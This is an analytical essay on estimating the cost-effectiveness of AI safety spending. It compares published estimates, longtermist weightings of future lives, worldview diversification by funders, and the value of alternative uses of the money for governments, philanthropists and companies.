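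*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* shows how widely one person's guesses can vary. The cautious case assumes that 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point, so each saves about 40 years of life per year of work. The median case assumes that 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by 5 points, so each saves about a million years of life per year of work. At $100,000 per researcher, these results correspond to about 40x and 1,000,000x. The assumed effect on risk accounts for a factor of 250 between the two cases, and the rest comes from the number of researchers, how long they work and the years of life at stake.

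| Assumption | Fall in risk from $100 million | Multiple | Basis for the effectiveness figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, first dollars | 1.2 in 100 million | about 4x | Chosen for the model |
| Cotra's $20 billion per basis point | 5 in 10 million | 160x | Conservative estimate for work on pathogens |
| 5 percent per doubling, 1 percent risk, $5 billion spent | 1.4 in 100,000 | about 4,600x | Suggestion in an online comment |
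| Rethink Priorities' megaproject | 3 to 7.5 in 100,000 | 9,600x to 24,000x | Commenter's summary of default settings that staff advise against trusting |
| Sempere's median for the AI safety community | 3.7 in 10,000 | about 120,000x | Guess about past achievements |

An analyst can reach almost any conclusion about the $100 million by choosing which published estimate in the table to use. The estimates aren't independent measurements of one quantity, and some start from different levels of risk, so the table doesn't show that the true value lies near the middle of the range.

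### A career measured in donations

Hazem, a first-year university student in the United States, built a calculator to help choose between a career in AI safety and making money to donate. It measures the good done by each option in dollars given to GiveWell's recommended charities. With the default settings, the calculator estimates that a new safety researcher does as much good as someone donating $5.1 million a year to those charities.

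Hazem models someone who graduates in 2029 and works until artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) arrives about 3.6 years later. He assumes that new researchers produce 30 percent as much as the average researcher in their first two years and 70 percent in the next two. The career adds up to about 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, out of roughly 15,000 such years for the field. Hazem then counts only 30 percent of the benefit, because someone equally good might otherwise have taken the job.

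The calculator also lowers the value of the donations. A child whose life a donor saves today might have survived anyway if AI soon ends poverty, and gains only a few years if AI soon kills everyone. After allowing for both possibilities, Hazem values donations at 74 percent of their usual worth. The same forecasts about AI affect both m_s and m_a.

In May 2026, Hazem added a correction. The calculator used a 0.75 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, which Hazem had attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25 percent. Hazem had also misdated the group's forecast of when general AI would arrive, giving January 2026 instead of January 2023. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't trace the 0.75 percent, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The post remains online unchanged, and Hazem now endorses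 it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

Replacing 0.75 percent with 25 percent would multiply the benefit by 33 and raise the equivalent donation to about $170 million a year, so the mistake made the estimate too low by Samotsvety's standards. But Hazem also counts about 90 billion people, most of whom haven't been born. Counting only the 8 billion alive today would lower the original $5.1 million to about $450,000. The result also still depends on the 5 percent per doubling, and the correction provides no evidence for that figure.

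### Measuring research instead of risk

Nobody can observe how much a project lowers the risk of extinction, so evaluators can instead measure something that should help lower it. Sempere suggests counting research papers, insights, contact with policymakers or mentoring, and adjusting each for quality, so that a paper twice as useful as another counts as two.

The adjustment can change the answer more than threefold. At $100,000 per researcher per year, the $100 million would pay for 1,000 years of work. Assume 5 percent per doubling and a 1 percent risk. If these researchers were as productive as the average, they would add 6.7 percent to the 15,000 years in Hazem's calculator, and the multiple would be about 15,000x. If they were all new graduates producing 30 percent as much, they would add only 2 percent, and the multiple would be about 4,600x.

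The 30 percent comes from a study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15 percent of the output. The study measured output by publications, though, and a safety researcher can publish many papers that have no effect on the risk. Quality adjustments are supposed to correct for this, but they require some of the judgement that counting papers was meant to avoid.

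Intermediate measures make some experiments possible. Sempere suggests comparing people whom a fellowship barely accepted with people it barely rejected. If the two groups were similar when they applied, later differences in their research are probably due to the fellowship. One year's intake would usually be too small, so the evaluator would have to combine several. Even a convincing result would show only that the fellowship produces more research, and the evaluator would still need to estimate how that research affects the risk.

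To compare a fellowship with a policy institute, evaluators need an exchange rate between different kinds of output. They can get one by asking informed people how much they value projects relative to each other. Suppose someone says a research lab is worth five times as much as a fellowship, and the fellowship ten times as much as a conference. The lab should then be worth 50 conferences. If the person says 20 when asked directly, at least one of the answers has to change. Sempere would ask several people and combine their answers on one scale, though this takes a lot of time and can hide the reasons for the ratings.

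He prefers these comparisons to checklists on which projects score points for various qualities. A project with twice as many points may be a hundred times as good. Direct comparisons allow for such gaps, but they measure only relative value. If the conference lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, the lab in the example lowers it by 50 in 100 million. If the conference's effect is really a tenth as large, the lab's is too. The ranking of safety projects then stays the same, but their value relative to malaria nets falls by a factor of ten.

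Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, said in the replies to Trazzi that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when choosing AI safety grants. Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, thought such organisations had little reason to publish their estimates, since they would receive money anyway and publication would expose them to criticism. Manifund has published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety. Videos are unusually easy to count, but the analysis does not establish how much a video lowers the risk.

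### When safety work does harm

The estimates so far mostly assume that safety work either lowers the risk or does nothing. It could also raise the risk by helping companies develop or sell dangerous AI sooner. One commenter on Hazem's calculator considered this its most serious omission and believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. An AI system that follows instructions reliably is safer in some ways, but it is also a better product, and the profits can pay for more powerful systems.

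Safety research can also change whether a company releases a system. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 4 percent. Without further research the risk would be 5 percent, so the company keeps the system off the market, where we assume it poses no danger. Research then lowers the risk to 3 percent, and the company releases it. The research has made the system safer but raised the chance of catastrophe from zero to 3 percent. This can happen because a company that accepts a 4 percent risk bears only a small part of the potential loss. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research would have lowered the risk by two percentage points.

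Small changes in timing could also outweigh the benefits of safety research. If, purely for illustration, an extra year to prepare for dangerous AI lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, each extra day would lower it by about 2.7 in a million. A budget that otherwise lowers the risk by one in a million would then do net harm if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than about nine hours. For a budget that lowers it by 1.4 in 100,000, the limit is about five days. This calculation leaves out the good that AI might do by arriving sooner.

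Sempere raises the related concern that warnings about AI becoming extremely powerful may encourage people to build it. He notes that the rationality community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk, played a part in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That history makes the concern plausible, but it doesn't show that the community raised the risk overall, because other companies might have built similar systems, perhaps with less attention to safety.

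Rethink Priorities' model allows for both failure and harm. The default settings for a small AI safety project include a 96.4 percent chance of no effect. If the project has an effect, it has a 70 percent chance of being good and a 30 percent chance of being bad, and a bad effect is 30 percent as large as a good one. Oddly, the multi-billion-dollar megaproject has an even higher chance of no effect, 97.3 percent. When a commenter questioned this, Rethink Priorities staff agreed that a larger project should be more likely to change something, for better or worse.

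Suppose the $100 million budget has the small project's probabilities, and that success would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000. The chance of success is 3.6 percent times 70 percent, or about 2.5 percent, so the expected reduction in risk is about 2.5 in a million, worth roughly 810x. The chance of harm is about 1.1 percent, and the harm would be 30 percent as large as the benefit. Subtracting the expected harm of about 100x leaves an overall multiple of about 700x.

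If the harm and the benefit are equally large, the multiple falls to about 460x. It reaches zero when the harm is 2.3 times as large as the benefit (70 divided by 30). If the harm is three times as large, the multiple is about −230x, so the $100 million makes the world worse off by $CG 23 billion. The 96.4 percent chance of no effect shrinks all these results but can't change their sign.

The sign matters especially when nobody knows how the money would otherwise be spent. At 700x, the safety budget does more good than some alternatives and less than others, so comparing them requires an estimate of m_a. At −230x, it does worse than spending the money on something useless but harmless, so the funder needs to know very little about the alternative.

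Rethink Priorities' default settings rule out the negative result, because they keep the harm smaller than the benefit. The model also draws each uncertain quantity independently, although some may be linked. For example, the projects that most influence AI companies might be the most likely both to prevent a catastrophe and to speed up development. Treating large benefits and large harms as unrelated could then give the wrong average, possibly with the wrong sign.

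When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, its estimates for existential risk projects swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next, because the events that matter are so rare. A project counts as saving lives in a simulation only if a catastrophe would have occurred and the project prevented it. If the project lowers the risk by one in a million, 150,000 simulations will contain an average of 0.15 such cases. Most sets contain none, and a single simulation in which the project causes a catastrophe can make the total negative. The estimates stabilize after billions of simulations, so the swings are not evidence that safety work is harmful.

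Hazem suggested accounting for possible harm by assuming, for example, a 90 percent chance that each doubling of effort lowers the risk by 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent. Each doubling then lowers the risk by 8 percent on average. The commenter who had raised the problem thought it more important to understand why earlier safety work had done harm and how to avoid repeating it. That advice is hard to follow, because people disagree about which work is harmful. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* says that some researchers are probably making things worse, but that everyone names different ones.

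A funder can respond by favouring work that seems unlikely to speed up AI. Sempere's example is interpretability, which studies how AI systems work internally, though funding it could still draw attention to how powerful AI may become. He also considers the argument that AI already gets so much attention that safety grants add little. If that is right, publicity is less of a concern for a budget spent in 2026 than it was for the field's early grants, but research that makes AI systems easier to sell could still lead to dangerous ones sooner.

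## How much depends on counting future people?

The multiples so far include only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future births, and counting those lives can make a safety budget thousands of times more valuable for the same reduction in risk.

### The arithmetic

If extinction costs F future lives for each present one, a budget's multiple rises by a factor of:

**1 + F**

A safety budget at 4x, roughly what the first dollars achieve in Jones's baseline, matches the children's charity's 1,000x when F is about 250, or 2 trillion future lives. The budget at 320x needs an F of only about 2. The formula counts a future life as 40 years, the average loss for a present person, so a full life of 80 years would count twice. If safety work raises the risk on balance, a higher F makes its multiple more negative.

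F depends partly on whether the world is worse when someone never comes to exist, an ethical question on which people disagree. It also depends on how long humanity would last if it survived AI, and on whether safety work lowers the risk permanently or only for a few decades.

### The case that future people settle the comparison

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares AI safety with anti-malaria nets, which it estimates save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1 percent or more, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1 percent of that risk. At those minimums, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. At the same rate, $100 million lowers it by one in a million, as in the 320x example.

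If only the 8 billion people alive today count, each $100 of safety spending saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as $100 spent on nets. But Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives is 100 trillion, which assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species. On that estimate, each $100 of safety spending saves 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as nets. Their higher estimates, 10^18 and 10^24 lives, allow for settling space and for conscious digital minds.

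With 100 trillion future lives, F is 12,500, and even the 4x budget rises to 50,000x. Nets can still do more good if the risk is tiny and money hardly affects it. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a 0.001 percent risk, of which $1 billion removes 0.001 percent. They call that combination unreasonable, but accept that there is no hard evidence on what AI safety work achieves. They wrote when the field's main foundation was spending less than $30 million a year on AI safety, so the next billion dollars probably achieves less now, but it would have to achieve 4,000 times less for nets to do as much good.

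A very high return on the next dollar doesn't justify unlimited spending, because returns fall as spending grows. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal form of it and leave open whether society should invest heavily in the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill count only the near-term effects of nets. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, object that other spending can also change the number of future people. They put nets in the same class as extinction prevention because both work mainly by changing how many people exist. A child saved from malaria may have children and grandchildren. If saving one person in a million made every later generation larger by one in a million, it would add as many lives as cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million.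 F would then multiply both sides of the comparison. Safety work regains its advantage if the population returns to its previous path, for instance because parents who lose a child often have another.

### How later dangers shrink F

Someone can count future people fully and still arrive at a small F. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a model in which humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. People who worry about extinction often put the risk near 20 percent a century, which gives an average of only five centuries.

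In this model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times the value of one century, whatever r is. Halving a 20 percent risk is worth the same as halving a 2 percent risk. When r is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

The table applies this to the $100 million budget, assuming 10 billion lives a century.

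| Assumption about the future | 1 + F | A 4x budget becomes | A 320x budget becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | 1 | 4x | 320x |
| One future generation, as in Jones's variant | 2 | 8x | 640x |
| 20 percent risk every century | about 6 | 25x | 2,000x |
| 1 percent risk every century | 125 | 500x | 40,000x |
| 0.1 percent risk every century | 1,250 | 5,000x | 400,000x |
| 100 trillion future lives | about 12,500 | 50,000x | 4,000,000x |

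The 4x budget does as well as the children's charity only if the risk in later centuries is about 0.5 percent or lower. The 320x budget does better than the charity even if that risk is 20 percent.

Making the effects of safety work last longer adds less value than one might expect. Thorstad calculates that lowering the risk from 20 percent to 18 percent in every future century would be worth just over half a century of human life, and lowering it to 2 percent would be worth 45 centuries. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than ours also raises the value of the work, but only modestly while the risk stays at 20 percent.

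The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value falls to 2.8 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the value is only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the danger ended.

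Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon, because technology creates most of today's risk and future technology will be more powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology itself. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally on safety.

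Thorstad leaves unanswered one argument that the danger is temporary, the one that matters most for AI safety. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity that can manage later risks. If so, humanity would gain far more by surviving AI than by surviving an asteroid. Nobody knows how likely that is, so the argument supports giving some probability to a large F, not assuming that F is large.

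Even a modest probability that extinction risk is low greatly increases the number of years humanity can expect to survive. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, contrasts the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent annual extinction risk with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Stern's figure gives humanity about 1,000 more years on average, and a tenth of it gives 10,000. Someone who finds both equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.018 percent, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The 4x budget then becomes about 275x.

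### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Averaging this way lets the largest imaginable future dominate the estimate. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a 0.01 percent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives. Many people would rather save a thousand lives for certain than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion, although the gamble saves a thousand times as many in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

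Their main reply is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. A guaranteed benefit can be turned into a long shot through a series of steps, each of which slightly lowers the probability and makes the prize vastly larger. Anyone who refuses the final long shot must refuse at least one of these steps, however much larger it makes the prize.

They also point out that people act on small probabilities all the time. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. On their estimate of effectiveness, the $100 million budget has about the same chance of preventing a catastrophe. A $10,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance, which is too small for everyday comparisons. But a rule that ignores probabilities below some cut-off has the odd consequence that a $100 million budget could pass while each of its hundred grants fails.

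None of this requires humanity to spread through the galaxy. The estimate of 100 trillion future lives is enough for AI safety spending to do more good than bed nets, and it is based on how long mammal species typically last, not on a small chance of a much longer future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, so it is more open to the objection about small probabilities.

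### If future people count for less

On some views, a person who never exists has lost nothing, so extinction is bad only for those it kills. F is then zero, and a budget's multiple is the same as when only present people were counted. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, used the world's average age and life expectancy to estimate the loss at 247 billion years of life, which would lower the 320x example to about 250x.

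AI complicates these views because an AI catastrophe need not cause extinction. A hostile AI, or a dictator using one, might rule a large population for as long as civilisation lasts. Greaves and MacAskill argue that preventing this would improve future people's lives rather than add more people, so it would count as a benefit even on many views that assign no loss to the future lives extinction would prevent. This argument is incomplete because different policies lead to different people being born, so perhaps nobody in the better future would be better off than they would otherwise have been. On some views, the two futures therefore can't be compared. Other views compare the people in one future with their counterparts in the other, and so rank the future with better lives higher.

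Discounting can have nearly as much effect as excluding future people. If a funder gives wellbeing 1 percent less weight for each year of delay, a constant population is worth a total of 100 years of life per person, however long humanity lasts. People alive today account for about a third of that, so F is only about 2. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails with even a modest discount of this kind. They reject such discounting, as do most moral philosophers, because they see no reason for wellbeing to matter less just because it comes later.

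### Why some funders don't use one scale

A funder who is unsure which view is right could give each one a probability and average the results. Coefficient Giving instead divides its money among different sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals. Each gets money according to how credible it seems overall. In *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of this giving, described these shares as different people with different values.

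Coefficient Giving does not appear to apply a $CG bar to its AI grants. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, defines the bar as a tool for the health and wellbeing portfolio. Grants against catastrophic risks go into five tiers instead. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) lowered the bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to 1,000x, and compared it with GiveWell's bar but not with anything in AI.

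Open Philanthropy staff created the tiers by ranking 18 months of past grants, asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one (Holden Karnofsky, 2023, *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*). They then estimated how much they could spend each year without running out of money for 20 to 50 years, and set the funding bar to match that amount. About 40 percent of the past spending was in the top four tiers, which would still be funded, and another 30 percent was in the fifth, which would be funded under some conditions. Karnofsky thought that estimating the value of each dollar would be better in theory, but no attempt had produced numbers he trusted enough to act on.

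The philosophical case for separate pots is that an average across moral views depends on the unit used. Open Philanthropy made this point in 2018 about weighing chickens against humans, and it also applies to future people. Suppose a funder gives a 10 percent probability to the view that future lives count fully, with F at 12,500, and 90 percent to the view that only present people count. The $100 million can either lower the risk of extinction by one in a million or save 20,000 children. If the unit is one present life, the average F is 1,250, and the safety spending is worth 10 million lives, compared with 20,000 for the alternative.

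But the unit could also be the total value on each view. Safety work then protects a millionth of the total on both views. The 20,000 children are 2.5 millionths of the total if only present people count, and almost nothing if future people count too, for a probability-weighted average of about 2.3 millionths. The children's charity now comes out higher, though the facts and probabilities are the same. Neither view gives the funder a reason to prefer one unit over the other.

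Dividing the money into pots also has practical advantages. Each area eventually runs out of excellent grants, and experience in several areas makes it easier to change course. But Coefficient Giving accepts that its approach does not maximise impact by any single standard. It also concedes that a philanthropist, unlike an investor, can't go bankrupt by betting everything on the best option.

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, shows that fixed budgets for each cause can waste money by every worldview's standard. Suppose that in one year the last million dollars spent on safety buys 10 units of risk reduction, and the last million spent on health saves 100 lives. The next year, the same amounts buy 5 units and save 200 lives. Moving a million dollars from health to safety in the first year and back in the second would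 gain 5 units of risk reduction and save 100 more lives overall.

Loans between the pots could capture this gain, and Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed for such deals. One commenter warned that if AI risk looks more alarming every year, its pot may keep borrowing and never repay, even though the pots are kept separate to protect the others in case that alarm is mistaken. Another pointed out that organisations can't plan if their funding swings from year to year.

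Separate funding pots are easier to defend for disagreements about values than for disagreements about facts. A grant lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount on every worldview, so a funder that refuses to put a value on future people could still publish its estimates of risk reduction. A commenter on *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* said they had never seen risk reduction calculated for an actual grant.

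Once a funder has reserved money for safety, the alternative use is another safety grant. Suppose the $100 million budget lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, and the best proposals the funder turned down would have lowered it by 0.8 in a million. The budget does 25% more good than those proposals whether F is zero or 12,500, because F changes the value of both by the same factor. η and the price of a healthy year also cancel out. A budget could do thousands of times as much good as malaria nets and still be a worse choice than a slightly better safety grant. F still matters when comparing a grant that prevents extinction with one that prevents a disaster from which humanity would recover, and when deciding how much money to reserve for safety.

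## What would the money have paid for otherwise?

When the $100 million comes from a reserve for AI safety, the alternative is another safety grant. Often there is no such reserve, and the alternatives depend on who paid. A finance ministry could have cut taxes, a foundation could have paid for vaccines, and an AI company could have bought more chips. The value of these uses ranges from about 0.1x to 1,000x, so knowing who paid narrows m_a a great deal, even if nobody knows what the payer would have done with the money.

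### What a government gives up

The simplest alternative is lower taxes. A dollar left with someone who earns $50,000 is worth $CG 1, but taxing that dollar costs more than a dollar, because people change what they do to avoid tax. Someone who turns down overtime because of the tax rate loses the pay, and the government collects nothing. Under *Circular A-94*, the cost-benefit rules of the US Office of Management and Budget, agencies put this extra loss at 25 cents per dollar raised and add a calculation that multiplies public costs by 1.25. The Biden administration replaced these 1992 rules in 2023, and *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) brought them back. At 25 cents per dollar, raising the $100 million costs taxpayers $125 million, so m_a is 1.25x.

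The comparison should include the extra 25 percent only if taxes would otherwise have been lower. If the government would have spent the money on roads instead, it would have needed the same taxes, so the burden is the same either way.

Borrowing less means lower taxes or more spending later. It may also leave more savings for private investment, which OMB assumes earns about 7 percent a year before tax. If people discount future consumption at half that rate, a dollar of investment that pays 7 percent forever is worth two dollars of consumption. If each dollar borrowed also displaces a dollar of investment, m_a could be as high as 2x.

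If the government would have funded another programme, the analyst can use the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

**MVPF = what recipients would pay for the programme ÷ its net cost to the government**

The net cost includes later effects on tax revenue and other spending. A cash payment that changes nobody's behaviour has an MVPF of 1. If recipients work less and pay less tax, the net cost rises and the MVPF falls. If a school programme raises its pupils' later earnings, the extra tax they pay lowers the net cost and raises the MVPF.

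Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, used experiments and natural comparisons to calculate the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) of 133 American policies from the past half-century. Most programmes for adults scored between 0.5 and 2, while spending on the health and education of low-income children averaged more than 5. In four expansions of children's health insurance, the government eventually got back an average of $1.78 for every dollar it spent.

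Very high MVPFs are sensitive to small errors in the estimated net cost. Perry Preschool, an early education programme, has an MVPF of about 44 because the government recovers 92 percent of the cost, so the benefits are divided by a net cost of only 8 cents per dollar spent. If the government recovered 84 percent, the MVPF would be about 22. A policy that recovers its entire cost has an infinite MVPF, but it doesn't really compete with the safety budget, since the government can afford both.

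The MVPF measures benefits in the recipients' own dollars, so Hendren and Sprung-Keyser give each group a weight, which is the value to society of one more dollar in that group's hands. Moving money from policy B to policy A raises welfare only if:

**weight of A's recipients × MVPF of A > weight of B's recipients × MVPF of B**

Under log utility, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone on $25,000 as to someone on $50,000. A programme with an MVPF of 5 for children in families on $25,000 is therefore worth 10x in $CG. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's lowest MVPF estimate for cuts in top tax rates is 1.16, which is worth about 0.12x if the people who benefit live on $500,000 a year.

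If the safety budget lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, the $3.4 billion benefit to Americans calculated earlier gives it an MVPF of 34, ignoring any effect on later tax revenue. In the baseline of Jones's model, its MVPF is about 0.4.

### British research and British hospitals

In Britain, the most likely alternative is other research. The AI Security Institute's money comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which will spend £58.5 billion on research over four years. Before the Treasury announced its extra £120 million, DSIT planned to give the institute £60 million a year (DSIT, 2025). DSIT plans to move money away from research programmes that underspend or perform poorly, so it is plausible that money not spent on the institute would have stayed in research.

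DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) puts the average long-run net benefit to the UK at £8 for each pound of civil research, or roughly 8x if the people who benefit earn about $50,000. The UK government's *Science and innovation* (2014) gave a return of 20 to 50 pence a year forever on each pound, which is worth about £6 to £14 at a discount rate of 3.5 percent. Both figures are averages, but a department with less money would presumably drop some of its weaker projects, so m_a could be well below 8x.

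The evidence on what an extra pound buys is better for health spending. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate, from 2008/09 data, that an extra £10 million for the National Health Service (NHS) produces 773 quality-adjusted life years. At the exchange rate used earlier, $100 million would buy about 5,800 such years. Valuing each at $CG 100,000 makes m_a about 6x.

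*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) reports that later studies, using several methods, also put the cost of a healthy year well below £20,000. It cites a projection that paying £1 billion more a year for new medicines would deprive other patients of nearly 120,000 healthy years. That is about £8,300 per healthy year, which would raise m_a to 9x.

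These figures assume that managers who have to save money cut the care that does the least good per pound. Rand points out in *Beyond the Margin* that real cuts may be less well targeted, so that patients lose something closer to average care. Rand argues that average care may cost more per healthy year than the £25,000 to £35,000 limit the government now applies to new treatments. At £35,000 per healthy year, m_a would be about 2x.

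### What a philanthropist gives up

A foundation with a funding bar has already estimated its own m_a. GiveWell sets its bar so that it expects to have just enough money to fund every opportunity above it, so if it lost some money, it would give up grants close to the bar. In 2026 it lowered the bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it thinks may lead to about $90 million in extra grants that year. Six times the benchmark is worth roughly 600x to 700x in $CG, depending on the mix of health and income benefits.

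Growing budgets lower m_a. When Coefficient Giving halved its global health bar to 1,000x, the break-even risk reduction for a $100 million safety budget that competes with those grants fell from 6.2 to 3.1 in a million, although nothing about AI safety had changed. Coefficient Giving was counting on future funding that depends on the price of very volatile assets. It warns that this money may never arrive and that the bar might then have to rise again.

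The grant a donor gives up can be worth less than the charity's average grant. In an example from GiveWell (2021), a charity can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and another $2 million where it is milder, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700 per life saved. But if the charity loses its last $1 million, the lives it fails to save would have cost $8,000 each. Saving young children's lives at that cost is valued at about 640x, compared with about 1,000x at $5,000.

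Most individual donors have no bar. Founders Pledge notes that money drawn to one charity might otherwise have gone to another charity, into savings or on the donor's own consumption. Suppose a donor who lives on $500,000 a year would have given half of the money to a charity at 1,000x and spent the rest. The half spent at home is worth only 0.1x, so m_a is about 500x. If the donor would have given away only a tenth, m_a is about 100x. (If the donor would have saved the money, its value depends on when and how they would later have spent it.)

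### What a company gives up

A company that maximises profit spends money on each activity until the last dollar earns the same return in all of them. The last dollar it spends on development, the last dollar it spends on price cuts and a dollar it pays to shareholders should then be worth about the same to the company, but they differ in how much they are worth to everyone else.

A dollar paid to a shareholder who lives on $500,000 a year is worth 0.1x, and a dollar paid into the pension of someone on $50,000 is worth about 1x. A dollar saved through lower prices is also worth about 1x to a customer on $50,000, and more to a poorer one.

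More capable AI is much harder to value. The closest evidence is the UK government's 2014 review, which found that the social returns to research are normally two or three times the private returns, because other people copy and build on the results. If that ratio holds for AI, and the company just breaks even on its last dollar of development, m_a is 2x to 3x. The review covered public spending on science in general, including aerospace and life sciences, so it is weak evidence about AI companies.

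It also leaves out any danger from the AI itself. In the earlier illustration, each extra day before dangerous AI arrived lowered the risk of extinction by 2.7 in a million. At that rate, if $100 million of development spending brought dangerous AI forward by five minutes, the harm would cancel a benefit of 3x. Since $100 million is about a day of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, a speed-up of five minutes doesn't seem far-fetched. A longer speed-up would make m_a negative, and moving the money out of development would then do good even if the safety work achieved nothing. Someone who expects faster progress to save many lives could instead put m_a far above 3x.

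| Who pays | Alternative use | Value per dollar | Break-even fall in risk for $100 million | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Lower taxes | 1.25x | 3.9 in a billion | Taxpayers on $50,000, 25 percent extra loss |
| Government | British health service | about 6x | 1.8 in 100 million | Cuts fall on the least effective care |
| Government | British research | about 8x | 2.5 in 100 million | Lost projects are as good as the average |
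| Government | American programmes for low-income children | about 10x | 3.1 in 100 million | MVPF of 5, families on $25,000 |
| Philanthropist | Next-best health grant | 1,000x | 3.1 in a million | Coefficient Giving's current bar |
| Individual donor | Own consumption | 0.1x | 3.1 in 10 billion | Donor lives on $500,000 |
| Company | Payments to shareholders | 0.1x to 1x | 0.3 to 3.1 in a billion | Shareholders live on $50,000 to $500,000 |
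| Company | Lower prices | about 1x | 3.1 in a billion | Customers on $50,000 |
| Company | More capable AI | 2x to 3x, or negative | 6 to 9 in a billion, or none | Depends on whether faster AI raises the risk |

A safety budget at 320x does more good than everything in the table except the health grant. At 4x, as in Jones's baseline, it does more good than lower taxes or payments to shareholders, but less than hospitals, research or children's programmes.

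These comparisons count everyone in the world. A government that counts only its own residents gets a much lower figure for safety, because most of the people the spending protects live elsewhere. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so the $100 million budget rated at 320x is worth about 14x to an American government that counts only Americans. (The MVPF of 34 is higher because it is based on $10 million per life, while Coefficient Giving values 40 years of life at $CG 4 million.) To a British government that counts only British residents, the same budget is worth about 3x, which is less than the estimate for the health service.

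### When other funders change their plans

A grant can also change what other people do with their money. GiveWell calls it leverage when a charity's spending causes a government or another donor to put money into a programme, and funging when it displaces money they would have put in anyway. In both cases, the analyst also has to value what the other funder would have done otherwise.

GiveWell illustrates this with an imaginary charity that buys $5,000 worth of pills. The purchase causes a government to spend another $5,000 on handing them out, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives in some other way. GiveWell has used three methods to work out the cost per life:

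| Method | Cost | Lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all costs equally | $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Count the government's money at 50 percent | $7,500 | 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's money, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | $5,000 | 750 | $6.66 |

The discount is 50 percent because the government's alternative saves half as many lives per dollar as the pill programme. GiveWell used discounts like this from 2014 to 2016, but since late 2017 it has used subtraction, because it thinks this best shows the effect of the charity's spending. 1,000 people survive with the charity and 250 without it, so the charity's $5,000 saves 750 lives.

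Subtracting the lives that the alternative would have saved can also reveal harm. If the government's alternative would have saved 1,200 lives, the charity's purchase leads to 200 more deaths overall. Counting all costs equally would still give $10 per life and make the purchase look like a success.

Compared with counting all costs equally, the new method doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. Governments and drug companies paid about 60 percent of the cost of its programmes, and GiveWell thought they would otherwise have spent most of that money on less valuable things. The Against Malaria Foundation's estimate fell by 20 percent, because other funders had paid for some of the net distributions that the foundation had considered but not funded.

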